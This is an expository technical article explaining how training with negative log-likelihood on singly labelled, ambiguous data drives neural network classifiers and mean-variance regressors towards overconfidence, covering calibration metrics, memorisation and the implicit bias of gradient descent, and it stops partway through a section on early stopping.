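# Why neural networks trained with negative log-likelihood become overconfident on ambiguous examples

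## Label distributions, negative log-likelihood and calibration

A classifier assigns an input, such as a photograph, to one of a fixed list of classes. A neural network classifier learns to do this by adjusting its numerical parameters to fit a collection of examples, and it gives every class a probability, for example 90% cat and 10% dog. Anyone who acts on those probabilities, like a hospital deciding which scans a doctor should check, needs predictions given a 90% probability to be correct about nine times in ten. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) found that large modern networks tend to be overconfident, meaning that the probability they give their top class is well above the rate at which that class is correct.

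One proposed cause of overconfidence is that some inputs have no single right label. Suppose a hundred people look at a small, blurry photograph, and seventy call it a cat while thirty call it a dog. A good prediction would be 70% cat and 30% dog. But a dataset usually stores only one person's label, and a large network can fit that label almost perfectly, predicting nearly 100% cat or nearly 100% dog.

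### From pixels to a loss

Developers split their labelled examples in two. They fit the network to the training set and hold back the test set to see how the network does on new inputs. For an input $x$ the network computes one real number per class, the logit $z_k$, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one:

$$\hat p(k\mid x)=\frac{\exp(z_k)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j)}$$

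When cat and dog are the only classes, the difference between their logits determines both probabilities. A difference of 0.85 gives 70% and 30%, a difference of 4.6 gives 99% and 1%, and no finite difference gives exactly 100%. The network's confidence is the probability of its top class.

These probabilities should match the label distribution $p(y\mid x)$, the true probability of each label given the input. For the blurry photograph, it is 70% cat and 30% dog. An ambiguous example is any input whose label distribution gives substantial probability to more than one label. In *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022) assume that labellers draw their answers for a given input independently from the same distribution, so the fraction of labellers who choose each label estimates its probability. With a hundred labellers, the standard error on the 70%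 is about five percentage points. With one labeller, the estimate is 100% for the chosen label and 0% for the other, which is exact only if every labeller would have chosen the same label. That single recorded answer is the observed label, and for the blurry photograph it is "cat" with probability 70%.

Training usually minimises the negative log-likelihood (NLL), also called the cross-entropy loss. Over $n$ examples with observed labels $y_i$ it is

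$$\text{NLL}=-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \log \hat p(y_i\mid x_i)$$

If the observed label is "cat", a prediction of 70% cat has an NLL of 0.36 and a prediction of 99% cat has an NLL of 0.01. If the observed label is "dog", the values are 1.20 and 4.61. Guo and colleagues note from the statistics literature that the average NLL over unlimited draws from the label distribution is lowest exactly when the prediction equals that distribution.

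The name "cross-entropy" comes from a more general formula, $-\sum_k q_k\log\hat p(k\mid x)$, in which the target $q$ is itself a distribution. With one observed label, $q$ is one for that label and zero elsewhere, and the sum reduces to the single term above. A target such as $q=(0.7,0.3)$ is a soft label. Some datasets collect several answers per example but store only the majority choice, called the voted label. A voted label is not a draw from the label distribution, because voting favours the more common answer. If each labeller has a 70% chance of calling the blurry photograph "cat", the voted label is "cat" 78% of the time with three labellers, 84% with five, and almost always with a hundred.

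### Why labellers disagree

The simplest reason is that the input lacks information. The blurry photograph shows an actual animal, and at a higher resolution everybody might agree that it was a cat. Gruber, Schenk and colleagues (2023), in *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning*, give lost colour in black-and-white images as another case, and write the label distribution as an average over whatever the input leaves out, $z$:

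$$p(y\mid x)=\sum_z p(y\mid x,z)\,p(z\mid x)$$

For the photograph, $z$ is the sharp scene in front of the camera. If 70% of the scenes that would produce these exact pixels contain a cat, the distribution is 70/30 even though each scene settles the question completely. (Strictly, that is a fact about animals and not about voters. The two agree only if people's guesses track how often such blurs turn out to be cats, so the meaning of $p(y\mid x)$ depends on who supplied the label, a stranger looking at the blur or the owner of the animal.)

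A sharper image doesn't resolve disagreement over the categories themselves. Labellers may all see every line of a child's drawing with pointed ears and a long snout, yet split 70/30 on what to call it. Such cases are common in language tasks. Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, gives the example "Is this comment toxic?" Plank uses "human label variation" to mean real disagreement and honest uncertainty about a hard item, but not errors such as attention slips.

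Errors are the remaining source. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) lists sloppiness, misread instructions and faults in the labelling interface. Random errors don't generally cancel out. Gruber and colleagues show that, with two classes, the recorded probability of "cat" is the true probability plus the probability of a false "cat" minus the probability of a false "dog". If every labeller flips their answer 5% of the time, the distortion is largest where the right answer is clearest, with a true 70% becoming 68% and a true 100% becoming 95%.

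The share of label disagreement caused by error varies by task. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* cites an analysis of two datasets of human judgements on chatbot answers, in which over 30% of the examples contained disagreement and fewer than a quarter of those cases were pure error. The share could easily be different for photographs of animals. Vote counts alone are not enough to separate the sources of disagreement. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) splits labelling error into the difficulty of the item, the stable tendencies of the labeller, and passing circumstances such as fatigue, which can make one person mark "Venus is closer to the Sun than Earth" true on one occasion and false on another. Asking the same person twice exposes this last kind of error. *VariErr NLI* (2024) instead collected an explanation with each label, which makes it easier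 to spot labels without a valid reason. Without such evidence, the reasoning tends to be circular, as *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (2025) points out. Researchers take disagreement as a sign that a task is subjective, then use the task's subjectivity to decide how much of the disagreement is genuine.

A dataset with one label per input contains none of this evidence. The NLL of a "dog" label is the same whether the labeller was guessing at a blurry image, made a considered judgement based on the snout, or clicked the wrong button. But the model should predict 70/30 for the blurry image and the drawing, and close to 100% cat for a clear photograph that somebody mislabelled.

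### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

Aleatoric uncertainty is spread in the labels themselves. Epistemic uncertainty comes from not having found the right predictor, because data are limited or the model is of the wrong kind. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, illustrate the difference by asking whether a coin will land heads or tails and whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means "heads" or "tails". Someone who speaks no Swahili may be at 50/50 on both questions, but can look up the answer only to the second.

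Gruber and colleagues measure aleatoric uncertainty by the variance of the label given the input, with cat coded as 1 and dog as 0. This variance is $0.7\times0.3=0.21$ for the blurry photograph and zero for a photograph that everyone calls a cat. More training photographs reduce epistemic uncertainty but don't change the 0.21.

You can't tell from a single predicted probability which kind of uncertainty produced it. *Experts Don't Cheat* (Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a predictor that outputs 50% heads for a coin. That is the best possible output if the coin is fair, but a poor one if the predictor is treating two coins with opposite biases as the same. Likewise, a network might output 70% cat for the blurry photograph because it has fitted the label distribution for that photograph, or because it gives 70% to a whole group of photographs that it fails to tell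 apart.

The boundary between the two kinds also moves with the choice of input. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show two classes that overlap when a single feature describes each example and separate cleanly once a second feature is available. An identity that Gruber and colleagues use makes the shift exact:

$$\mathrm{Var}(Y\mid x)=\mathbb E\big[\mathrm{Var}(Y\mid x,Z)\big]+\mathbb E\big[(\mathbb E[Y\mid x,Z]-\mathbb E[Y\mid x])^2\big]$$

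For the blur, let $Z$ be the sharp scene. Knowing $Z$ settles the label, so the remaining variance is zero and the variance that $Z$ explains is $0.7\times0.3^2+0.3\times0.7^2=0.21$. All of the uncertainty came from missing information. For the child's drawing, a sharper scan adds nothing, and the whole 0.21 remains unless the labeller's identity is added to the input, which might predict the label fairly well. The terms "aleatoric" and "epistemic" therefore have a clear meaning only in a fixed setting, and *Machine Learning* (2025), a review, warns that authors don't use them consistently. If the input is fixed as the pixels the network receives, the blur and the drawing both carry aleatoric uncertainty, and a network that outputs 99% cat for either one leaves out most of it.

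### Calibration, and a calibrated model that is wrong everywhere

Checking a prediction against the label distribution requires many labels per input. Calibration is a weaker requirement that one label per input is enough to test. A classifier with predicted class $\hat Y$ and confidence $\hat P$ is perfectly calibrated, in the definition of Guo and colleagues, if

$$P(\hat Y=Y\mid \hat P=c)=c\quad\text{for every } c\in[0,1]$$

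Of all the inputs that get 80% confidence, 80% should be right. Since confidence varies continuously, a finite test set can only approximate this. The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE), which sorts $n$ predictions into $M$ bins $B_1,\dots,B_M$ of similar confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and mean confidence:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^M\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m)-\text{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

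If a network assigns "cat" a probability of 99% on each of a hundred photographs like the blurry one, about seventy will have the observed label "cat", so the gap between confidence and accuracy is about 0.29. ECE uses only the top class's probability. Stricter versions of calibration also cover the smaller probabilities, but they need more data to estimate.

Both definitions average over inputs that received the same probability, so errors in opposite directions can cancel out. Suppose half the photographs in a test set are clear cats, on which everyone agrees, and the other half are 70/30 in favour of cat. A model that outputs 85% cat for every photograph is right on all of the clear half and 70% of the ambiguous half, or 85% overall, so it is perfectly calibrated and its ECE is zero. Yet its output is 15 points too low on every clear photograph and 15 points too high on every ambiguous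 one. In *Beyond calibration*, Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022) construct a similar classifier, calibrated and as accurate as possible, whose probabilities differ from the true ones at every input. They also give a clinical example in which a calibrated test assigns a group of patients a 60% risk of cancer, when some of them certainly have cancer and the rest have a 20% risk.

The per-input error is the gap between the predicted distribution and the label distribution at one input. Baan and colleagues measure it by total variation distance, $\tfrac12\sum_k|\hat p(k\mid x)-p(k\mid x)|$, which with two classes is the absolute difference between the predicted and true probabilities of "cat". The table below compares three predictors on the half-clear, half-ambiguous test set. The last column gives their scores against voted labels from a large panel, which are all "cat".

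| Prediction for "cat" | Mean per-input error | Mean NLL | ECE, one drawn label | ECE, voted label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The label distribution (100% or 70%) | 0 | 0.305 | 0 | 0.15 |
| 85% always | 0.15 | 0.423 | 0 | 0.15 |
| 99% always | 0.15 | 0.699 | 0.14 | 0.01 |

NLL ranks the first two correctly, while ECE ties them. Perez-Lebel and colleagues explain why with a known decomposition of the expected loss into three parts. The calibration loss is the part ECE is meant to measure. The grouping loss comes from giving the same probability to inputs whose label distributions differ. The irreducible loss comes from the randomness of the labels themselves. For the constant 85%, the parts are 0, 0.117 and 0.305. People running an ordinary benchmark don't know the irreducible loss, so a test NLL of 0.423 might come from a flawed model on this test set or a perfect model on a harder one.

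The voted-label column gives the better-calibrated predictor the worse score. Baan and colleagues argue that a predictor that reproduces human label distributions exactly must look miscalibrated against majority votes, because its top class always matches the vote while its confidence stays below 100%. Here that predictor gets an ECE of 0.15, while the one that is 29 points overconfident on every ambiguous photograph gets 0.01.

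Temperature scaling, a common repair for miscalibration, divides all the logits by one positive number $T$ before the softmax:

$$\hat p_T(k\mid x)=\frac{\exp(z_k/T)}{\sum_j\exp(z_j/T)}$$

Developers choose $T$ after training by minimising NLL on held-out data. A $T$ above one lowers confidence and a $T$ below one raises it, but the top class never changes, so accuracy stays the same. For example, $T=5.4$ reduces a logit difference of 4.6 (99% cat) to 0.85 (70% cat). A clear photograph with the same logits would also drop to 70%, because the same $T$ applies to every input.

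### Interpolation and memorisation

A network interpolates its training set when it fits every training label, so that its training error is zero. With two classes, assigning each observed label a probability of 51% is enough. The NLL is then still 0.67 per example, and the network can reduce it only by becoming more confident in the observed labels.

Memorisation is about one example at a time. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, defines it by comparing networks trained with and without the example. For a training algorithm $A$, a dataset $S$ and its $i$-th example,

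$$\text{mem}(A,S,i)=P_{h\sim A(S)}[h(x_i)=y_i]-P_{h\sim A(S^{\setminus i})}[h(x_i)=y_i]$$

where $S^{\setminus i}$ is the dataset without that example, $h$ is a trained network, and the probability covers the randomness of training. Feldman counts a label as memorised when the difference exceeds some fixed threshold such as 0.5. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (2026) gives the example of a cat picture that carries the label "chair". Networks that trained on the picture output "chair" for it, and no other network would.

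A network can interpolate while memorising very little, if the rest of the data already predicts most of the labels. At the other extreme, *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (Becker, Konrad and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work in which networks fit completely random labels with 100% training accuracy. With ten classes, each of those labels would have a memorisation score of about 0.9, since a guess is right one time in ten. A network can also memorise without interpolating. In Feldman's theory, memorising some noisy labels can help even when fitting all of them does not, because an unusual photograph may be the dataset's only example of a rare kind, and the learner can't know in advance whether its label is wrong.

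A network that interpolates, fitting every training label, has to memorise some labels of ambiguous examples. Suppose the training set contains a thousand photographs like the blurry one, each with one observed label, and a network trained without any one of them would call that photograph a cat. About 300 of the labels are "dog". An interpolating network fits all 300, and because there is no way to predict from the rest of the data which photographs have those labels, it has memorised them. The 700 "cat" labels score close to zero on Feldman's measure, which depends on the predicted class and ignores the network's probabilities. But a network that gives those 700 photographs a 99% probability of "cat" is still 29 points overconfident on each of them.

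## What the loss rewards when each input has one label

A network that interpolates its training data may still give the observed labels only 51% probability. When each photograph has one label, training with NLL pushes that probability towards 99%, because the loss is lowest when the network gives 100% to whichever label the dataset contains. If a photograph had unlimited labels that split 70/30, a prediction of 70/30 would have the lowest NLL.

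### Unlimited labels

Take a single input, and write $p_k$ for the true probability of label $k$ and $\hat p_k$ for the predicted one. The expected NLL over draws from the label distribution splits into two terms:

$$-\sum_k p_k\log\hat p_k=\underbrace{-\sum_k p_k\log p_k}_{\text{entropy}}+\underbrace{\sum_k p_k\log\frac{p_k}{\hat p_k}}_{\text{KL divergence}}$$

The entropy measures the spread of the labels and doesn't depend on the prediction. The KL divergence is a measure of how far the prediction is from the label distribution, and it is never negative. To see this, use the fact that $\log t\le t-1$, with equality only at $t=1$. Summing over the labels with $p_k>0$,

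$$-\text{KL}=\sum_k p_k\log\frac{\hat p_k}{p_k}\le\sum_k p_k\Big(\frac{\hat p_k}{p_k}-1\Big)=\sum_k\hat p_k-1\le 0$$

Both inequalities are equalities only when $\hat p_k=p_k$ for every label. So only the label distribution minimises the expected NLL, and the minimum is its entropy.

For the blurry photograph, the entropy is 0.61 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Predicting 99% cat adds a KL divergence of 0.78, so the expected NLL is 1.39.

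The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) proves the two-class case with calculus. In its example, a weather forecaster announces a probability of rain $q$ when the true probability is $a$, and is paid the log of the probability they gave to the actual outcome. The derivative of the expected pay is zero when $a/q=(1-a)/(1-q)$, which holds only at $q=a$. Statisticians call a payment rule strictly proper if announcing the true probability is the only way to maximise expected pay. The textbook also shows that at the optimum, the top class's probability equals the chance that the top class is right. A network that minimised the expected NLL would therefore be 70% confident about the blurry photograph and right 70% of the time.

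### One label

A training set contains a finite list of labels, and the network minimises the sum of the losses on that list. Suppose that an input appears $m$ times, $m_k$ of them with label $k$, and let $f_k=m_k/m$ be the label frequencies. Its contribution to the sum is

$$-\sum_k m_k\log\hat p_k=m\,\big[\text{entropy}(f)+\text{KL}(f\,\|\,\hat p)\big]$$

This is the same expression as before with $f$ in place of $p$, so by the same proof the best prediction is $\hat p=f$. If the network's predictions at different inputs can vary independently, it minimises the whole sum by outputting the label frequencies at every input.

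For an input that appears once, the observed label distribution $f$ has zero entropy, and the loss $-\log\hat p(y\mid x)$ falls towards zero as the predicted probability of the observed label approaches 100%. The true label distribution affects this loss only by determining which label was drawn.

Repeating an input a few times doesn't help much. If an input with a 70/30 label distribution appears $m$ times, all of its labels agree with probability $0.7^m+0.3^m$, which is 58% for two appearances, 37% for three, 17% for five and 3% for ten. When the labels all agree, the prediction that minimizes training loss still gives that label 100%.

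*Understanding Instance-Level Label Noise* (Liu, 2021) takes this result as the definition of memorising noisy labels: a model memorises them if it outputs each class as often as that class appears among the input's recorded labels. If an input is recorded three times, twice as class 1, the model outputs class 1 two-thirds of the time. Exact repeats are rare in practice, so Liu suggests thinking of near-copies instead, such as ten similar cats from CIFAR-10 (a standard set of small photographs in ten classes), each with its own label from a crowd worker. However, matching the label frequencies across such a group does not determine the model's confidence on any one photograph. If seven of the cats are labelled "cat" and three "dog", a network that memorises each near-copy separately outputs the two labels in those proportions, but it may be almost certain each time.

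The gradient of the loss shows the same thing from the side of training. The NLL of observed label $y$ is $-z_y+\log\sum_j\exp(z_j)$, and its derivative with respect to the logit $z_k$ is

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial z_k}\big(-\log\hat p(y\mid x)\big)=\hat p_k-\mathbb 1[k=y]$$

which is the prediction minus the target. Suppose that the network currently outputs 70% cat. A "cat" label gives the cat logit a derivative of $-0.3$, so gradient descent raises that logit with a strength of 0.3. A "dog" label lowers it with a strength of 0.7. Over many labels for the same photograph the average push is $0.7\times0.3-0.3\times0.7=0$, and the prediction stays where it is.

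If the photograph has one label, and that label is "cat", nothing balances the upward push. It is 0.3 at 70% confidence, 0.01 at 99% and 0.0001 at 99.99%. It vanishes only at certainty, which no finite logits produce. (How far gradient descent gets in a run of ordinary length is a separate question.)

### A second label for the same photograph

Suppose that a network has fitted the observed label of each blurry photograph with 99% confidence, and that a new labeller then looks at the same photographs. The memorised label is "cat" with probability 0.7, and the new one matches it with probability 0.7. The memorised label is "dog" with probability 0.3, and the new one matches with probability 0.3. The network therefore agrees with the new labels at a rate of

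$$0.7^2+0.3^2=0.58$$

The model is therefore 99% confident but 58% accurate, a gap of 41 points. Always answering "cat" would have been right 70% of the time, so memorising also lowered accuracy by 12 points.

The expected NLL on the new labels is

$$-0.58\log0.99-0.42\log0.01\approx1.94$$

against 0.61 for a prediction of 70/30. On the original labels the order is reversed: the memorising network has a loss of 0.01 and the 70/30 prediction has 0.61. Training for longer makes the first comparison worse, because each tenfold reduction in the probability left for the other label adds about 0.97 nats to the loss on new labels. At 99.9% confidence it is 2.90.

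Lowering the network's confidence fixes only part of this problem. If the network has to keep its memorised labels as top classes, its best confidence is 58%, which gives an expected NLL of 0.68. It is then perfectly calibrated, but its NLL is still worse than the 0.61 it would get by predicting the label distribution, because its top class is "dog", the less likely label, on 30% of the photographs.

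The damage depends on how ambiguous the input is. The table repeats the calculation for other two-class label distributions.

| Label distribution | Accuracy of the likelier label | Accuracy of the memorised label | Expected NLL at 99% on the memorised label | Expected NLL of the label distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100/0 | 100% | 100% | 0.01 | 0 |
| 95/5 | 95% | 90.5% | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| 90/10 | 90% | 82% | 0.84 | 0.33 |
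| 70/30 | 70% | 58% | 1.94 | 0.61 |
| 50/50 | 50% | 50% | 2.31 | 0.69 |

Certainty does no harm when everyone would give the same label. But for a photograph whose labels would split 95/5, which most people would call fairly clear, memorising more than doubles the loss.

These figures are for new labels on the training photographs. The loss alone doesn't determine how the network generalises to photographs it has never seen.

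The Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the predicted probabilities and the target, is also strictly proper, as Mucsányi and colleagues prove. With a single label, it too is lowest when the network gives that label 100% probability, but it penalises the resulting overconfidence less than NLL does. On new labels for the blurry photographs, the memorising network's expected Brier score is 0.82, about double the label distribution's 0.42, whereas its NLL is about triple that of the label distribution.

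### When a network can treat every input separately

The argument assumed that the network sets its prediction at each input independently. Three conditions have to hold for this to be roughly true.

Inputs must be nearly unique for each to have only one label. Photographs and paragraphs of text usually are, but a table with two yes-or-no columns has only four possible rows, each of which might appear thousands of times. Liu adds that rare inputs may also have noisier labels because unusual things are harder to recognise, in which case the inputs that most need several labels have the fewest.

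The network must also be flexible enough to give neighbouring inputs very different predictions. Jordahn, Harrison and colleagues (2026) point out in *Deep Heteroskedastic Regression* that a smooth two-class network can't be very confident close to its decision boundary. We can use their bound to estimate roughly how much flexibility is needed. Suppose two blurry photographs lie a distance $d$ apart, one labelled "cat" and the other "dog", and the difference between the network's two logits changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance. To give both labels 99% probability, the network needs a logit difference of $+4.6$ at one photograph and $-4.6$ at the other, so $Ld$ must be at least 9.2. If $Ld$ is only 2, the network can't give both labels more than 73%.

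With another million photographs, each with one label, the training loss is still lowest when the network predicts every training label with certainty. But similar photographs are closer together, so the network's predictions must change more steeply between those with different labels to reach that minimum.

The last condition is long training, since a run that stops as soon as the network interpolates can leave the confidence modest.

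A model without this flexibility behaves differently. In the extreme case, it can't tell the thousand blurry photographs apart and gives them all the same logits. When it predicts 70% cat, the 700 "cat" labels raise the cat logit with a combined strength of $700\times0.3=210$, and the 300 "dog" labels lower it with the same combined strength, $300\times0.7=210$. These effects cancel, as they would with a thousand labels for one photograph, so training settles at the group's label frequency. With a thousand labels, that frequency is typically within about 1.5 percentage points of the true probability of 70%.

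If pooling groups clear cats with blurry ones, the model settles at an average that is wrong for both, like the constant 85% predictor on the half-clear, half-ambiguous test set. Mucsányi and colleagues describe a related failure in logistic regression, which can only draw a straight boundary. If the true pattern is curved, no setting of the model's parameters reproduces the label distribution, so the model is not guaranteed to be calibrated even with unlimited data.

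Two toy experiments show pooling in small networks. Mucsányi and colleagues drew points in the plane from two overlapping Gaussian clouds, one for each class, so that Bayes' rule gives the exact label distribution at every point. They trained a two-layer network with NLL, and its predicted probabilities nearly matched the true ones. The largest deviations were in the corners, where there were few points. Each point had its own coordinates and a single label, so near-unique inputs alone don't produce overconfidence. According to the textbook, the network wasn't expressive enough to overfit that many points. The experiment didn't include a much larger network trained on the same data, which would have been a useful comparison.

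Liu trained a two-layer network on a disc of one class inside a ring of another. With clean labels, the predictions were concentrated. With 20% random labels, the boundary became blurred and less certain. Liu interprets this as the network memorising a mixture of labels. I'd call it pooling, because a network that had memorised each point separately would have been confident at each one.

In their textbook, Mucsányi and colleagues use their experiment to argue that NLL does not itself encourage overconfidence, because the loss rewards a spread-out prediction wherever the labels are spread out. They call the common claim that it does a misconception, but add that their argument holds for infinite data. On a finite dataset where the model usually sees one label per input, a sufficiently expressive model can fit that label arbitrarily closely and become extremely overconfident. The disagreement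 is therefore mostly about which quantity to call "the loss", since the textbook is right about the expected NLL and the common claim is right about the summed NLL that a large network minimises on a typical image dataset.

### Regression, where the loss has no floor

The same problem is more severe when the network predicts a number. Suppose that the task is to estimate a person's age from a photograph, and that the people who would look like this photograph have an average age of 40 with a standard deviation of 5 years. A common design has the network output a mean $\mu$ and a variance $\sigma^2$ for each input, which together define a Gaussian distribution over ages. Leaving out a constant, the NLL of an observed age $y$ is

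$$\tfrac12\log\sigma^2+\frac{(y-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

*On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2022) compares this loss with ordinary squared error, which has no variance to learn. ("Heteroscedastic" means the spread varies from input to input.) If the true mean and standard deviation are $\mu_0$ and $s$, the expected loss is $\tfrac12\log\sigma^2+\big(s^2+(\mu-\mu_0)^2\big)/2\sigma^2$. It is lowest at $\mu=\mu_0$ and $\sigma=s$, so with unlimited data the network should output a mean of 40 and a standard deviation of 5. Mucsányi and colleagues trained a three-layer network on a dense toy dataset of this kind, and the network recovered both the means and the standard deviations well.

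Now suppose the photograph appears once, with a recorded age of 47. The network can set $\mu=47$, which removes the second term and leaves $\log\sigma$. Every tenfold reduction in $\sigma$ then lowers the loss by another 2.3 nats, without limit, because a Gaussian's peak density keeps rising as it narrows. In classification, the loss on one label can't fall below zero because a probability can't exceed one.

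The gradients also differ. With a residual $r=y-\mu$, the derivative of the loss with respect to $\sigma^2$ is $(\sigma^2-r^2)/2\sigma^4$. When the residual is zero, this is $1/2\sigma^2$, which is always positive and grows as the variance shrinks. Jordahn and colleagues conclude that the predicted variance falls towards zero faster and faster. In a classifier, by contrast, the gradient shrinks as the classifier approaches certainty.

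The difference between the memorised age and a second age drawn for the same photograph has a variance of $2s^2=50$, because both ages vary. If the network has shrunk $\sigma$ to half a year, its expected loss on the second age is about 99, compared with 2.1 for the true mean and standard deviation. The corresponding losses in the classification example are 1.94 and 0.61.

One perfectly fitted example is enough to make the loss unbounded, as Wong-Toi, Boyd and colleagues (2025) explain in *On the Effect of Regularization on Nonparametric Mean-Variance Regression*. They study an idealised version in which the mean and the precision (one over the variance) can be any reasonably smooth functions, with penalties on how sharply each one varies. With no penalties, or a penalty on only one function, the loss has no lower bound, so there is no solution. A penalty on the precision alone fails because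 the mean can pass through every data point while the precision is a huge constant, which incurs no penalty because it doesn't vary. Penalties on both functions, plus an upper limit on the precision, guarantee that a solution exists. The theorem concerns idealised functions, and real networks usually have a penalty on their weights instead, so it doesn't determine what any particular network will do.

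Experiments in the earlier conference paper, *Understanding Pathologies of Deep Heteroskedastic Regression* by Wong-Toi, Boyd and colleagues (2023), agree with the general picture. The group trained small networks on simulated data, four standard tabular datasets and a climate dataset, over a grid of penalty strengths. With weak penalties, the mean fitted the training data almost perfectly and the predicted spread nearly vanished. With a strong penalty on the mean and a weak one on the precision, the mean was flat and the predicted spread matched each residual. Good fits occupied a region in between. A single diagonal line through the grid should always cross that region, so the group recommends searching along the line instead of the whole grid.

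Other fixes change the training procedure. β-NLL, from *On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks*, multiplies each example's loss by a power of its predicted variance, so that examples with a high predicted variance keep their influence on the mean. The "faithful" method stops the variance output from affecting the network's shared layers and trains the mean as if with squared error. Both methods address poor estimates of the mean, but neither removes the incentive to shrink the variance once the residual is zero. The results of Jordahn and colleagues support this. They measured test NLL on UTKFace (faces labelled with ages) and California Housing (house prices), before and after multiplying all of a network's predicted variances by a single number fitted on held-out data.

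| Training method | UTKFace, before | UTKFace, after | California Housing, before | California Housing, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian NLL | 27.4 | 3.37 | 0.679 | 0.546 |
| β-NLL | 12.1 | 3.32 | 0.449 | 0.434 |
| Faithful | 104 | 3.60 | 0.494 | 0.494 |

The collapse on UTKFace is severe with all three methods, but rescaling the predicted uncertainties by a single number corrects most of it. The networks often ranked their predictions correctly from least to most uncertain and got only the scale of the uncertainty wrong. Most of the molecular properties the group tested show the same pattern, except zero-point vibrational energy, where the loss was already good before rescaling.

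There was little to correct on California Housing. Jordahn and colleagues suspect this is because they stopped training very early on the tabular datasets, before the networks interpolated the data. That fits the condition that training must be long, but the tabular networks also differed in architecture and data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training length.

They propose training a network for the mean alone, freezing it, and fitting the variance on held-out examples, using simple linear functions of the network's internal layers. The network has not fitted the held-out ages, so its residuals there aren't close to zero and the variance can be fitted to real prediction errors. This gave a test NLL of 3.25 on UTKFace, better than any of the methods in the table, and 0.519 on California Housing, where β-NLL was better. On one molecular property, 200 held-out examples were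 enough to beat the networks that had learned the mean and variance together. The fitted variance includes the errors of the mean as well as the spread of the labels, so it describes how far off the prediction is likely to be and can be larger than the variance of the label distribution.

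## How gradient descent drives confidence towards certainty

When each input has one label, a flexible model can always lower its training loss by becoming more certain of that label, but finite logits never give a probability of 100%. How certain the model gets therefore depends on the path that training takes. For logistic regression, the simplest classifier trained with NLL, mathematicians can work out where that path leads and what happens at inputs outside the training set.

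Logistic regression multiplies each feature of the input by a weight and adds up the results. Write $w$ for the list of weights, and code "cat" as $y=+1$ and "dog" as $y=-1$. The model is

$$\hat p(\text{cat}\mid x)=\sigma(w^\top x),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

so $w^\top x$ is the difference between the cat and dog logits. The weights, seen as an arrow, have a direction and a length (the norm, $\|w\|$). The direction determines which photographs fall on the cat side of the boundary, and so the top class. The norm determines the confidence. Doubling it doubles every logit difference, which turns 70% into 84% and 90% into 99% without changing a single top class. Temperature scaling does the same in reverse, since dividing the logits by $T$ is the same as dividing the norm by $T$.

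### Why the weights grow without limit

A training set is linearly separable if some choice of weights puts every example on the side of the decision boundary that matches its observed label. When there are at least as many features as examples, such weights almost always exist, whatever the labels are. Requiring $w^\top x_i=y_i$ at each of $n$ examples gives $n$ equations in at least $n$ unknowns, which have a solution unless some example is a linear combination of the others. The model could therefore fit every label even if someone had labelled the blurry photographs by tossing a coin.

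*The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) shows that if some weight vector separates the data, gradient descent with small enough steps makes the norm of the weights $w$ grow forever while the training loss tends to zero. Moving $w$ a little way in the direction of the separating vector always lowers the loss, because every example becomes slightly better fitted, so the gradient isn't zero at any finite $w$. But gradient descent drives the gradient of this loss towards zero, which can only happen if the norm of $w$ keeps growing.

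A single example shows how fast this happens. Let $m=y\,w^\top x$ be its margin, the logit difference in favour of the observed label. For large $m$ the NLL is about $e^{-m}$, and so is the push that gradient descent gets from it. With time measured in suitable units,

$$\frac{dm}{dt}\approx e^{-m}\quad\Rightarrow\quad m\approx\log t$$

The probability left for the other label is then about $1/t$, so reaching 99.9% takes about ten times as long as reaching 99%.

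For a whole dataset, Soudry and colleagues prove that

$$w(t)=\hat w\log t+\rho(t)$$

where $\rho(t)$ stays bounded for almost every dataset. The vector $\hat w$ is the shortest one that gives every training example a margin of at least 1, known as the maximum-margin solution. Gradient descent finds it because the pushes shrink exponentially with the margin. After a while, only the examples closest to the boundary have any influence on the direction. The direction settles slowly, with an error that shrinks like $1/\log t$, while the training loss falls like $1/t$.

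For a new photograph $x$, the logit difference is also roughly $\hat w^\top x\,\log t$, which tends to plus or minus infinity unless $x$ lies exactly on the boundary. The predicted probability therefore tends to 0 or 1. A linear model can't become certain about its training photographs while staying uncertain about the rest. Each new label that contradicts the top class has a loss of about $|\hat w^\top x|\log t$, so the test NLL grows like $\log t$ even though the training NLL goes to zero.

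Soudry and colleagues saw the same pattern in a convolutional network they trained on CIFAR-10 without regularisation. The norm in the table is for the last weight layer.

| Epoch | Norm | Training loss | Training error | Validation loss | Validation error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 13.6 | 0.1 | 4% | 0.52 | 12.4% |
| 400 | 20.3 | 0.002 | 0.07% | 0.77 | 9.1% |
| 4000 | 27.5 | 0.00003 | 0% | 1.18 | 8.9% |

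They argue that the rising validation loss doesn't mean the model is getting worse, and advise developers to watch the validation error instead. That is good advice for anyone who uses only the top class, but the network did get worse for people who use its probabilities, since its validation loss more than doubled while its error fell by less than four points.

### Stopping before the model fits the noise

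Soudry and colleagues' theorem holds for any separable data, noisy or not. Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression*, asked what the growing norm does when the labels are random draws. In their data model, the inputs come from a Gaussian distribution with covariance $\Sigma$, and the labels follow a logistic rule with true weights $w^*$:

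$$x\sim\mathcal N(0,\Sigma),\qquad p(y\mid x)=\sigma(y\,x^\top w^*)$$

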